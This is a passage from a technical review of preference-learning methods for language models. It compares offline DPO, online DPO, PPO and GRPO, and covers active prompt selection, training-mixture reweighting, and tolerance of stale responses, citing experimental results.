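where $K$ is the number of clusters, $N$ is the number of draws so far and $T_j$ is the number from that cluster. With 125 clusters and one draw from each, the bonus is about 2.2. After ten draws from each, it is only 0.11, so DOTA explores widely at first and later concentrates on the clusters that score well.

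Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs with high scores produce large DPO gradients. The argument is incomplete because the gradient depends on how quickly the log-probabilities change with the model's weights, which their current difference doesn't determine. The case for the score therefore rests mainly on experiments.

*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MetaAPO, which starts from a dataset of old preference pairs. A small neural network gives each old pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, based on how well the policy fits it. With probability $1-w$, the policy writes eight new answers to that pair's prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight $w$ on the old one and $1-w$ on the new one. MetaAPO therefore generates new answers mainly where the policy fits the old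 pair badly. It updates the small network regularly as the policy changes.

The table gives one result for each method. The scores are percentages on different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method, policy and measure | Random selection | Active selection | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based selection, Qwen2.5 7B, win rate with GPT-5-mini as the judge | 58.1 | 51.6 | Not tested |
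| DOTA, Llama 3 8B, average of four open-ended tests | 57.21 | 61.88 | 61.95 |
| MetaAPO, Llama 3.1 8B, win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 42.61 | 47.48 | 46.13 |

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, active selection didn't consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Active selection sometimes protected the policy's general abilities. With the DeBERTa and Beaver judges, Gemma-2B lost a lot of benchmark accuracy under random selection, but its accuracy changed by less than half a point under active selection. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, however, Llama 3.2 3B gained one point with random selection and lost nine with active selection. These averages cover only three runs each, so they don't show that active selection reliably protects those abilities.

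DOTA used 30% of the prompts in each round and came close to the result of training on all of them. It needed $5.97\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $19.80\times10^{18}$ for the full pool and $5.82\times10^{18}$ for random selection. It also averaged 42.8% on benchmarks with objective answers, compared with 39.3% for random selection, so a preference shared by the training and evaluation judges doesn't explain the whole gain.

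How each method chooses pairs may explain some of the disagreement. The uncertainty-based method selects pairs with large gaps in implicit reward before the judge has labeled them. If the judge then prefers the answer with the higher implicit reward, a large gap gives the pair little weight in the DPO update. DOTA's score includes the judge's preference, so it targets pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. The two studies also used different models, prompt pools and training settings. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

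MetaAPO collected new answers for about 58% of prompts, which accounts for its claimed 42% reduction in annotation. A reward model labelled the answers, so the method saved computing time, not human work. Yang and colleagues report that it took 53% less time than ordinary online DPO. Prompt selection explains only part of its success. When the researchers kept the adaptive selection but gave old and new pairs equal weight, the win rate fell to 39.25%, below the result for random selection with learned weights.

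### How selection changes the mixture

Any rule that selects prompts by how much the policy can learn from them also changes the mix of requests in training. Suppose half the pool is easy problems that the policy solves 95% of the time, and the other half is harder problems that it solves 50% of the time. The policy tries each problem eight times, and the developer skips any problem whose answers are all right or all wrong. About 34% of the easy problems and 99% of the harder ones remain, so only about a quarter of the training prompts are easy.

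The mixture then shifts as the policy improves, even though the pool stays the same. If the policy learns to solve the harder problems 90% of the time, more of them drop out and the share of easy problems rises to 37%.

MetaAPO can change the mixture in a similar way. Suppose that explanations make up 90% of the pool and quick facts 10%, and that the policy fits the old pairs for explanations much better. If the average weight $w$ is 0.8 for explanations and 0.2 for quick facts, the method selects 20% of the explanations and 80% of the quick facts. Quick facts then make up 31% of the training prompts. MetaAPO trains only on the selected prompts, so it also leaves out the old pairs for the other prompts in that round.

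This shift could help if the policy most needs training on requests that are underrepresented in the pool. But the requests that are difficult for the policy are not necessarily the ones that matter to users. A rare kind of puzzle could take up much of the training just because the policy keeps getting it wrong.

Selection can also accidentally favour long answers. Suppose that each token lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.5 on average. Without a correction for length, the uncertainty formula gives a prompt with 200-token answers a score of 100 and a prompt with 20-token answers a score of 10. Prompts that ask for explanations would then be chosen over those that ask for quick facts, even if the policy were equally uncertain about every token. DOTA's score has a related bias. If a 200-token answer beats a 100-token one, the pair scores $+50$, but if the shorter answer wins, it scores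 $-50$. The method would therefore return most often to prompts where the judge prefers the longer answer. Zhang and colleagues leave out the length correction because they want to measure the model's preference over the whole answer.

If the policy's habits carry over between types of prompt, such a bias could make it too wordy on quick factual questions. Fixing the share of each type in advance and using active selection only within each type would prevent this, though it might lose some of the benefit of active selection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sampling equally from every cluster averaged 39.7% on the objective benchmarks, little better than the 39.3% for random selection. Always taking the highest-scoring cluster raised the average to 40.9%, and adding the bonus for seldom-tried clusters raised it to 42.8%, so variety helped when combined with selection by score. They didn't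 test active selection within fixed shares.

### Checking and correcting the mixture

A developer can look for a mismatch between the generation prompts and users' requests by sorting the prompts and a sample of the requests into the same groups. The groups should separate requests that call for different kinds of answer, such as explanations and quick facts, and each group must be large enough to test. A language model can do most of the sorting while people check a sample of its decisions.

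The next step is to check the judge within each group, using answers from the current policy and labels from people or another trusted source. Dong and colleagues' reward model, for example, chose correctly on 99.4% of ordinary chat comparisons in a public benchmark, but on only 65.1% of difficult ones. Its accuracy was 87.8% on safety and 86.4% on reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they only prompted to judge was right on 93.6% of the ordinary comparisons and 44.3% of the difficult ones, which is worse than guessing.

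Small samples make these figures uncertain. If a judge agrees with 65 of 100 trusted labels, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be between about 56% and 74%. Narrowing the margin of error to five points takes roughly 400 labels per group. Developers who can't collect that many should focus on the groups they expect to give the most weight. They should also repeat the check later in training, because the policy's answers will have changed.

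After checking the judge, the developer can compare each group's share of the training data with its share of users' requests. The relevant count is of the pairs that reach the DPO loss, since filtering and active selection may already have changed the mixture. Suppose 90% of these pairs concern type A and 10% type B, while users send 30% type A and 70% type B. Dividing each target share by the corresponding training share gives the weights

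$$w_A=\frac{0.30}{0.90}=\frac13,\qquad w_B=\frac{0.70}{0.10}=7.$$

Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight makes the average reflect the target mixture. But the result now depends heavily on a small number of type B pairs. A standard measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average about as precise. As a fraction of the actual number of pairs $n$, it is

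$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{0.9\times(1/3)^2+0.1\times7^2}=\frac{1}{5}.$$

A dataset of 10,000 pairs would therefore have an effective size of only about 2,000, assuming the loss is equally variable for both types. A partial correction, such as weighting A and B to equal shares, would reduce the effective size less. The weights would be 0.56 and 5, and the effective size would be 36% of the pairs, though the mixture would still differ from the one users send.

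In online DPO, resampling the prompts is usually better than reweighting the losses. The developer can draw 30% of the prompts from type A and 70% from type B before the policy generates any answers, so every pair has the same weight. In a batch of 64, about 45 pairs would then come from type B, whereas with reweighting about six pairs would carry 70% of the total weight. Resampling also uses less computing time on answers that would have little effect on training.

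The drawback of resampling is repetition. Suppose the pool contains 9,000 type A prompts and 1,000 type B prompts, and 7,000 of 10,000 draws are type B. The draws then use each type B prompt seven times on average and each type A prompt about 0.33 times. The policy writes new answers each time, so a repeated prompt can still produce new preference pairs. But the type B pairs still cover only 1,000 requests, and the policy may learn to answer those requests without improving much on others.

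Neither method corrects the judge's errors. If the judge is right only 45% of the time on type B, giving those pairs a weight of 7 makes its mistakes seven times as influential. The developer needs to fix the judge first, or keep the weight low until better labels are available. The same applies to active selection, which may favour prompts where the policy and a mistaken judge disagree.

Weights also cannot replace missing prompts. If the pool contains no requests of type B, the weight would be 0.70 divided by zero, and there would be no losses to multiply. A pool can also match the group shares and still have gaps within a group. For example, its quick-fact questions might cover capital cities but not the medicine doses users ask about. A developer can find such gaps by testing the policy on real requests from each group, but filling them requires new prompts, either from users who agree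 to share their requests or from a model that has seen suitable examples. The judge must pass the same check on those prompts before its labels are worth training on.

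## Why offline DPO trails PPO

A developer can choose or reweight unlabelled prompts only if the policy generates its own answers during training, as it does in PPO but not in offline DPO. The two methods differ in several other ways, and most comparisons change several of them at once. Online DPO removes only some of the differences, so its likely gain over offline DPO depends on which ones cause offline DPO to trail PPO.

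### Five differences between the methods

| Part of the gap | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO with a reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | People, other models or an old copy of the policy | The current policy | Changed: the current policy |
| What judges responses outside the labelled pairs | Only the policy's own implicit reward | A separate reward model | Changed: a separate reward model |
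| Prompts without labelled pairs | Can't use them | Can use them | Changed: can use them |
| Size of the reward | Sees only which response won | Uses the score | Unchanged: sees only which response won |
| Loss | Classifies pairs | Raises expected reward, with a KL penalty on the policy's own responses | Unchanged: classifies pairs |

A developer can remove these differences between offline DPO and PPO one at a time. For example, HyPO adds only the KL penalty to offline DPO, while another option is to train on fresh pairs that the policy itself judges, without a separate reward model.

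### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues, who devised the three-response example, also compared PPO, offline DPO and iterative DPO on real tasks. They used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are now several generations old. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on dialogue and safety, and for Code Llama 34B on programming.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
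|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, average reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | $-2.12$ | $-2.86$ | $-2.96$ | $+1.69$ |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the reward gap between offline DPO and PPO, as scored by a reward model that was not used in training. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons against offline DPO's and lost 30%. Against iterative DPO's, they won 36% and lost 28%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

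Iterative DPO matched PPO's share of safe answers but was much less helpful. Offline DPO's helpfulness was low partly because of how Xu and colleagues prepared the preference pairs. They marked the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The offline run in the table left out the pairs with two safe answers, which were the only ones labeled by helpfulness. When the researchers kept those pairs and removed only the ones with two unsafe answers, the helpfulness score rose to $+2.46$, but the share of safe answers fell to 80.8%. After the same extra fine-tuning on safe answers that DPO had, PPO scored $+4.47$ and gave safe answers 99.6% of the time.

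The programming results are the worst for DPO. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests. Both PPO and iterative DPO learned from those tests, so a reward model's errors can't explain PPO's lead. The size of the reward can't explain much of it either, because PPO received 10 points for a correct program and none for an incorrect one, and a preference pair containing a correct and an incorrect program records the same distinction.

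That leaves the loss and how the researchers built the pairs. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem. If none passed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. So on the hardest problems, only the rejected response came from the model, and this wasn't a clean test of online DPO. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, offline DPO's pairs came entirely from the dataset. After one pass through them, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This may be an extreme case of DPO making both responses in a pair less likely.

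PPO didn't always help either. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the fine-tuned model's 30.0%. The one trained with iterative DPO solved 20.9%.

### A comparison with the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* controls the data more tightly. Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B, another older model, on five preference datasets. They ran offline DPO on each dataset's pairs, then fitted a reward model to the same pairs and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO therefore had no extra labels or prompts, which removes one of the five differences. They did not test online DPO, so we can't tell from the results how much of PPO's lead it would recover.

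| Category | PPO's average lead, in points | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $+2.9$ | $+0.5$ to $+6.6$ |
| Safety | $+2.3$ | $-0.7$ to $+12.1$ |
| Reasoning | $+1.3$ | $-1.0$ to $+5.4$ |
| Instruction-following | $+0.1$ | $-1.1$ to $+1.6$ |
| Factual knowledge | $-0.1$ | $-0.4$ to $+0.7$ |
| Truthfulness | $-2.5$ | $-8.0$ to $+2.2$ |
| Overall | $+0.7$ | $+0.1$ to $+1.2$ |

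PPO was ahead of DPO on every dataset. Its overall lead is small but statistically significant, and coding is the only individual category in which the lead is significant.

PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare answers from different chatbots. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead on safety by an average of 0.2 points. PPO also gained less in instruction-following on Chatbot Arena, so it may have stayed safer simply because it followed the volunteers' preferences less closely.

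PPO may lead in reasoning because it changes how the model answers. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, even when the prompt contained no example of this. Training a policy on its own answers can reinforce this habit because it earns a higher score. Offline DPO can instill the same habit, but only if the chosen responses in its dataset show it more often than the rejected ones. If this explanation is right, online DPO should recover some of PPO's lead.

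Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, using the UltraFeedback data. DPO averaged 64.1 overall, and PPO averaged 64.9 with a reward model the same size as the policy. (They describe DPO as the better method here, but PPO scored higher.) Switching to the 70-billion-parameter reward model added another 0.9 points, and offline DPO has no direct way to use such a model.

### Learning to judge and learning to write

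It is odd that PPO beats offline DPO when both use the same labels. A reward model fitted to a set of pairs can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new responses doesn't add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that offline DPO and RLHF produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum of each loss. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the optimal policy.

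To find out which condition fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss throughout. They trained a reward model from the same Pythia model and on the same TL;DR summarisation pairs as offline DPO. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. They call this online DPO, although the policy from the start of each round wrote all of that round's responses.

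With GPT-4o as the evaluator, this method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's across a range of dataset sizes. Both methods used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of updates, so PPO's loss can't be necessary for this kind of gain. A round that started from the offline DPO policy also improved that policy without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training pairs by adding prompts from supervised fine-tuning, but the win rate barely rose. At least on this task, being able to use unlabelled prompts doesn't explain much of the gap.

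Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. You can check a route through a maze by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find the route you need to know the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy has to choose each word with the rest of the summary in view. If neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn well from a dataset too small to teach the policy directly. Training the policy on that reward model's scores then limits the search to policies that are optimal for a fairly simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search through all policies.

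This explanation requires that judging is simpler for the task, that training favours simple reward models, and that the policy can learn to score well under the reward model. Swamy and colleagues found some support for the first requirement. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

They also changed the task so that judging a summary was no easier than writing one. When the policy had to summarise each post in two words, the extra round improved the win rate by only about one point. In another test, the extra round brought no improvement. The reward there was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the policy's summary in the same order. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the human summary, and a model that knows it could write it out. Both results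 fit the explanation, but all the experiments used summarisation and small models. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one method to improve on another.

If this explanation is right, online DPO should gain from a separate reward model much as PPO does. The gain should shrink with more labels, because the policy would learn directly from the labelled pairs if there were enough of them. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to be larger on tasks that require long-range planning.

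### An alternative explanation for the better judge

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* agrees that a separate reward model often judges better than DPO's implicit reward, but proves that a policy's probabilities can rank answers correctly even if the policy can't write good ones. This undercuts one reason for expecting the implicit reward to judge worse. For the implicit reward to put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the probability of writing a correct answer needs to rise by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

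With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that ranks answers perfectly may still need about 45 million attempts to write one.

The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. A small Pythia model's implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the Pythia model couldn't produce any correct routes, even for the networks it was trained on.

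The paper instead attributes the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on exact words. A separate reward model scores an answer from its internal representation of the text, which can be similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising one answer's reward can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it.

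This doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how many examples a model needs, but it leads to a different prediction for online DPO. A separate reward model should help whenever the policy expresses familiar ideas in new words, even if judging a response is no simpler than writing one. Its advantage may disappear when the subject changes, as it did in the paper's tests.

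### What each model is able to represent

Both explanations assume that data is limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where data is unlimited and optimisation is perfect, but the models may be too simple. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, and a policy is misspecified if no setting gives the best policy. In the table, RLHF means fitting a reward model and then finding the best available policy for it, which PPO does only approximately.

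| Reward model can represent the true reward? | Policy can represent the best policy? | RLHF compared with offline DPO | Online DPO with labels from the true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is as good or better | May not close the gap |
| No | Yes | Offline DPO is as good or better | Has nothing left to gain |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Equal | Can beat both |
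| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either can win | Not settled |

RLHF can outperform DPO when the policy is too simple but the reward model is not. For example, suppose the policy must use the same probability of a long answer for every prompt, and the reference policy writes long answers half the time. On 30% of prompts, a long answer is worth five points more than a short one because it includes an essential warning. On the other 70%, it is worth one point less. The average advantage of a long answer is $0.3\times5-0.7\times1=0.8$ points, so with $\beta=0.5$ the RLHF policy gives long answers 83% of the time.

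DPO learns a different policy because it learns from how often long answers win, and its loss gives too little weight to the large wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, long answers win 99.3% of comparisons on the prompts that need a warning and 26.9% on the others, or 48.6% overall. The DPO policy therefore gives long answers only 47% of the time. Its average reward falls from 0.40 to 0.38, while RLHF raises the average reward to 0.67.

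Fresh pairs don't help here. The policy gives long answers equally often on both kinds of prompt, so the same proportion of pairs contains one long and one short answer. Long answers still win 48.6% of those mixed pairs, and online DPO also ends up at 47%.

If the reward model is too simple, DPO has the advantage because it learns from the preferences directly. Shi and colleagues give online DPO labels from the true preferences, which in practice would mean asking people during training. But ordinary online DPO gets its labels from a reward model, so that model's errors affect it as they affect PPO, and it loses this advantage. Their result that online DPO can beat both PPO and offline DPO also depends on true labels.

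The scale of the rewards can affect the gap between RLHF and online DPO even when neither model is misspecified. Shi and colleagues prove that, with suitable pair sampling, the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective. The approximation error can grow with the range of rewards because the sigmoid flattens at large reward differences. Its slope is about 14 times lower at a difference of 4 than at 0.4. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) at reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale.

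They tested misspecification on the same model, GPT-2 Large, by freezing parts of it. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When the whole policy could learn but most of the reward model was frozen, online DPO with true labels beat RLHF. These results match the theory, though GPT-2 Large is far smaller than the models developers now train.

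Shi and colleagues also make an argument about limited data that resembles Swamy and colleagues'. Suppose a reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labelled pairs, a reward model designed to rely on only a few features can reach an error of roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is roughly $d/n$. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, the reward model's error would be about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward because each token's probability also depends on how the reference policy would continue the answer.

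The proof covers only two-token answers, and the method that achieves this error can require a great deal of computation. A method that needs less computation has a weaker guarantee, an error of roughly $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the same example, this is larger than DPO's error once there are more than about 14,500 pairs. In the paper's experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, however, ordinary reward models learned more accurately than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

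### How much tuning and data explain

A good deal of the gap that these theories try to explain could come from how carefully researchers set up each method. The programming results of Xu and colleagues give the clearest reason to suspect this. They improved PPO in three steps, by rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. The table shows the effect with Code Llama 34B on the introductory APPS problems.

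| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO before these changes | 18.0% |
| PPO with rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

Without the three changes, PPO would have looked far worse than DPO at programming. The changes mattered much less on dialogue. The basic version of PPO already earned a reward of 0.706 there, above iterative DPO's 0.678, and the changes raised it only to 0.718.

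DPO can also improve a great deal without any change to its loss. In the safety experiment, offline DPO initially gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%, and filtering the pairs raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful, as described above. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning, so it depended less on the data.

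In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Offline DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 versions of preference data, a spread of 9.5 points, while PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7. DPO scored 61.0 on UltraFeedback, while PPO scored at most 58.7 on any of the four other datasets. UltraFeedback rates each answer both overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead.

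A developer with poor preference data should therefore improve the data before switching to PPO. But better data usually helps both methods, so it may not close the gap between them. PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, was 1.2 points, as large as on any of the others.

Carefully tuning DPO doesn't remove the gap either. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO at length and report much higher scores for it than earlier papers had, yet it still trailed by 10 to 12 points. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explains the gap on its own. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but worse at writing answers. Tuning offline DPO to classify pairs more accurately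 may therefore do little to improve the policy's answers.

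## How far online DPO closes the gap

Online DPO trains the policy on answers it generates during training, which offline DPO can't do. Several studies have measured how much this helps, but few include PPO, and most use GRPO instead. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped loss but drops the value model, so a tie between online DPO and GRPO is only indirect evidence of a tie with PPO.

### Online DPO and GRPO

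Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two experiments. One used math problems from the NuminaMath collection, and a program checked the answers. The other used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. Neither experiment included PPO.

The mathematics columns below show the percentage of problems solved. The AlpacaEval 2 column shows length-adjusted win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark, scored here by GPT-4o.

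| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
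| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO. Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on each test, too little to rank them. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

The results on user requests are less uniform. Online DPO beat GRPO by eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by four on Arena-Hard, where it closed about three quarters of the gap. When the evaluators were swapped, online DPO led on both benchmarks by four or five points. The refresh interval also mattered more. At an interval of 10, the policy kept 95% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but only 39% on Arena-Hard.

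The offline runs had disadvantages besides old responses. With 1,000 prompts and 32 pairs per update, a full run of 1,500 updates goes through the prompts 48 times. Offline DPO would train on the same 1,000 pairs on every pass, while online DPO could train on up to 48,000 different ones. Choosing the best checkpoint limits the harm from this repetition, but the online policy still had far more data to learn from. On mathematics, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy, and the offline run didn't. This difference can't explain the results on user requests, where every DPO run kept its reference policy fixed.

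### A direct comparison with PPO

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with online DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on No Robots, a set of 10,000 human-written demonstrations, and trained one reward model for both methods on preferences labelled by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also compared the final policies' answers with human-written ones. In the asynchronous runs, the policy trained on one batch of responses while a slightly older copy generated the next.

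| Method | Win rate against human answers | Average length in tokens | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 198 | |
| Online DPO | 57.2% | 286 | 213 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 291 | 154 |
| PPO | 53.0% | 220 | 507 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 229 | 446 |

Online DPO won more often than PPO and trained in less than half the time. But its answers were 30% longer, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. The two policies had similar reward model scores, so GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers could account for much of the four-point difference in win rate.

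PPO may also have had worse settings. Noukhovitch and colleagues reused online DPO's settings for PPO, apart from a lower KL coefficient, and they attribute PPO's lower win rate to its being unstable in training and hard to tune. Xu and colleagues' programming experiments showed how much tuning can change PPO's results. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore showed only that online DPO did at least as well as a lightly tuned PPO. They had no offline run, so their experiment doesn't show how much of any gap online DPO closed.

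They also trained Rho-1B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the school problems in GSM8K. Online DPO raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 52.2%, compared with about 50% for PPO. The PPO figure comes from another team's paper, which used different hardware and more training samples. That team's improved version of PPO, VinePPO, reached 53.4% but took about 68 hours, while online DPO took three and a half.

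These results agree with Guo and colleagues' summarisation study, in which raters preferred online DPO to RLHF. Xu and colleagues found that PPO did much better than iterative DPO on programming, but their iterative DPO took some of its chosen responses from a dataset. The evidence for parity is therefore reasonably good for chat, summarisation and school mathematics, but weak for long programs and other tasks that need many correct steps. All these comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier.

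### How old the responses can be

Noukhovitch and colleagues mainly asked how much staleness each method could tolerate. They used the TL;DR summarisation task, with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy. The policy wrote $N$ small batches of summaries at a time and was then updated once on each batch, so at $N=1$ every update used fresh responses. At $N=64$, the policy wrote new summaries only four times in a run of 256 updates. A much larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences for evaluation.

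PPO did best when the responses were completely fresh. It lost little at $N=2$ and progressively more as $N$ rose. The PPO runs all followed the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model, so staleness seemed to slow PPO down rather than change its course. Online DPO kept much more of its performance as $N$ rose, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even its $N=64$ run ended close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model didn't make training more robust to stale responses.

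One reason may be that a preference between two answers remains valid after the policy has changed, and DPO can still train on it. A policy gradient estimates how to raise the current policy's average reward, so it needs responses from that policy or weights that correct for responses from an older policy. These weights can become extreme. If each token of a 100-token answer has become 5% more likely since the answer was sampled, the whole answer is $1.05^{100}\approx 131$ times as likely. PPO limits the problem by using a separate probability ratio for each token and clipping these ratios, but clipping also discards some of the signal.

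In this experiment, online DPO samples two answers per prompt and PPO samples one, which could also have affected the results. As a control, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled two answers and fine-tuned the policy on the better one. This method performed badly with stale responses too, so they suggest that online DPO is robust because it contrasts a chosen answer with a rejected one.

Later work has made GRPO more tolerant of stale responses as well. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), a version that kept sampling from one old policy for ten iterations did about as well on mathematics as the on-policy version. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few stale responses with very large weights can dominate GRPO's updates. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training on responses up to 128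 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on competition mathematics and code with a simple off-policy method. A team that can't keep its responses fresh therefore has alternatives to online DPO, although these papers compare their methods with GRPO, not PPO.

### Making old pairs work like fresh ones

If online DPO can learn from rather old responses, it may not need new ones at all. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) tests this with two changes to offline training. The method regularly replaces the reference policy with the trained policy from one step earlier. It also clips the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss, so tokens whose ratio is outside that range contribute nothing to the update.

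Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and the same reward model labelled the old and new responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Offline with humanline changes | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Online | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Online with humanline changes | 26.8% | 26.1% |

The changes removed almost all the gap without any new responses. But the old responses were unusually suitable, because they came from another copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Responses from Gemma 2 9B worked about as well.

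A larger policy, Gemma 2 27B, was more sensitive to which model wrote the offline responses. With responses from Llama 3 8B, the modified offline DPO reached 56.3%, compared with 66.5% for online DPO. With responses from Gemma 2 9B, it reached 67.5%, but online DPO still led by 74% to 61% before the correction for length. Training on offline responses that had very low probabilities under the starting model also produced worse policies, so the method still needs data close to what the policy would write.

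In this study, "online" meant generating new responses every 32 updates. Each round also began with a new reference policy, while the offline baseline kept its original one. Some of the seven-point gain from online DPO may therefore come from moving the reference, especially since the moving reference produced most of the improvement in the modified offline runs. How the reference moves also matters, because setting it equal to the updated policy at longer intervals worked much less well.

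The paper's explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, such as when they treat a 20% chance of a large prize as if it were 30%. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh argue that fresh responses resemble what people think a model is likely to produce, and that clipping imitates the distortion in people's judgement. They assume that findings about money carry over to text, and they don't measure how people perceive a model's output. Their experiments support the training method, but its success could have other explanations.

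In the same study, online DPO and GRPO perform almost equally, at 25.0% and 25.1%. However, GRPO had only two responses per prompt, which removes one of its main advantages.

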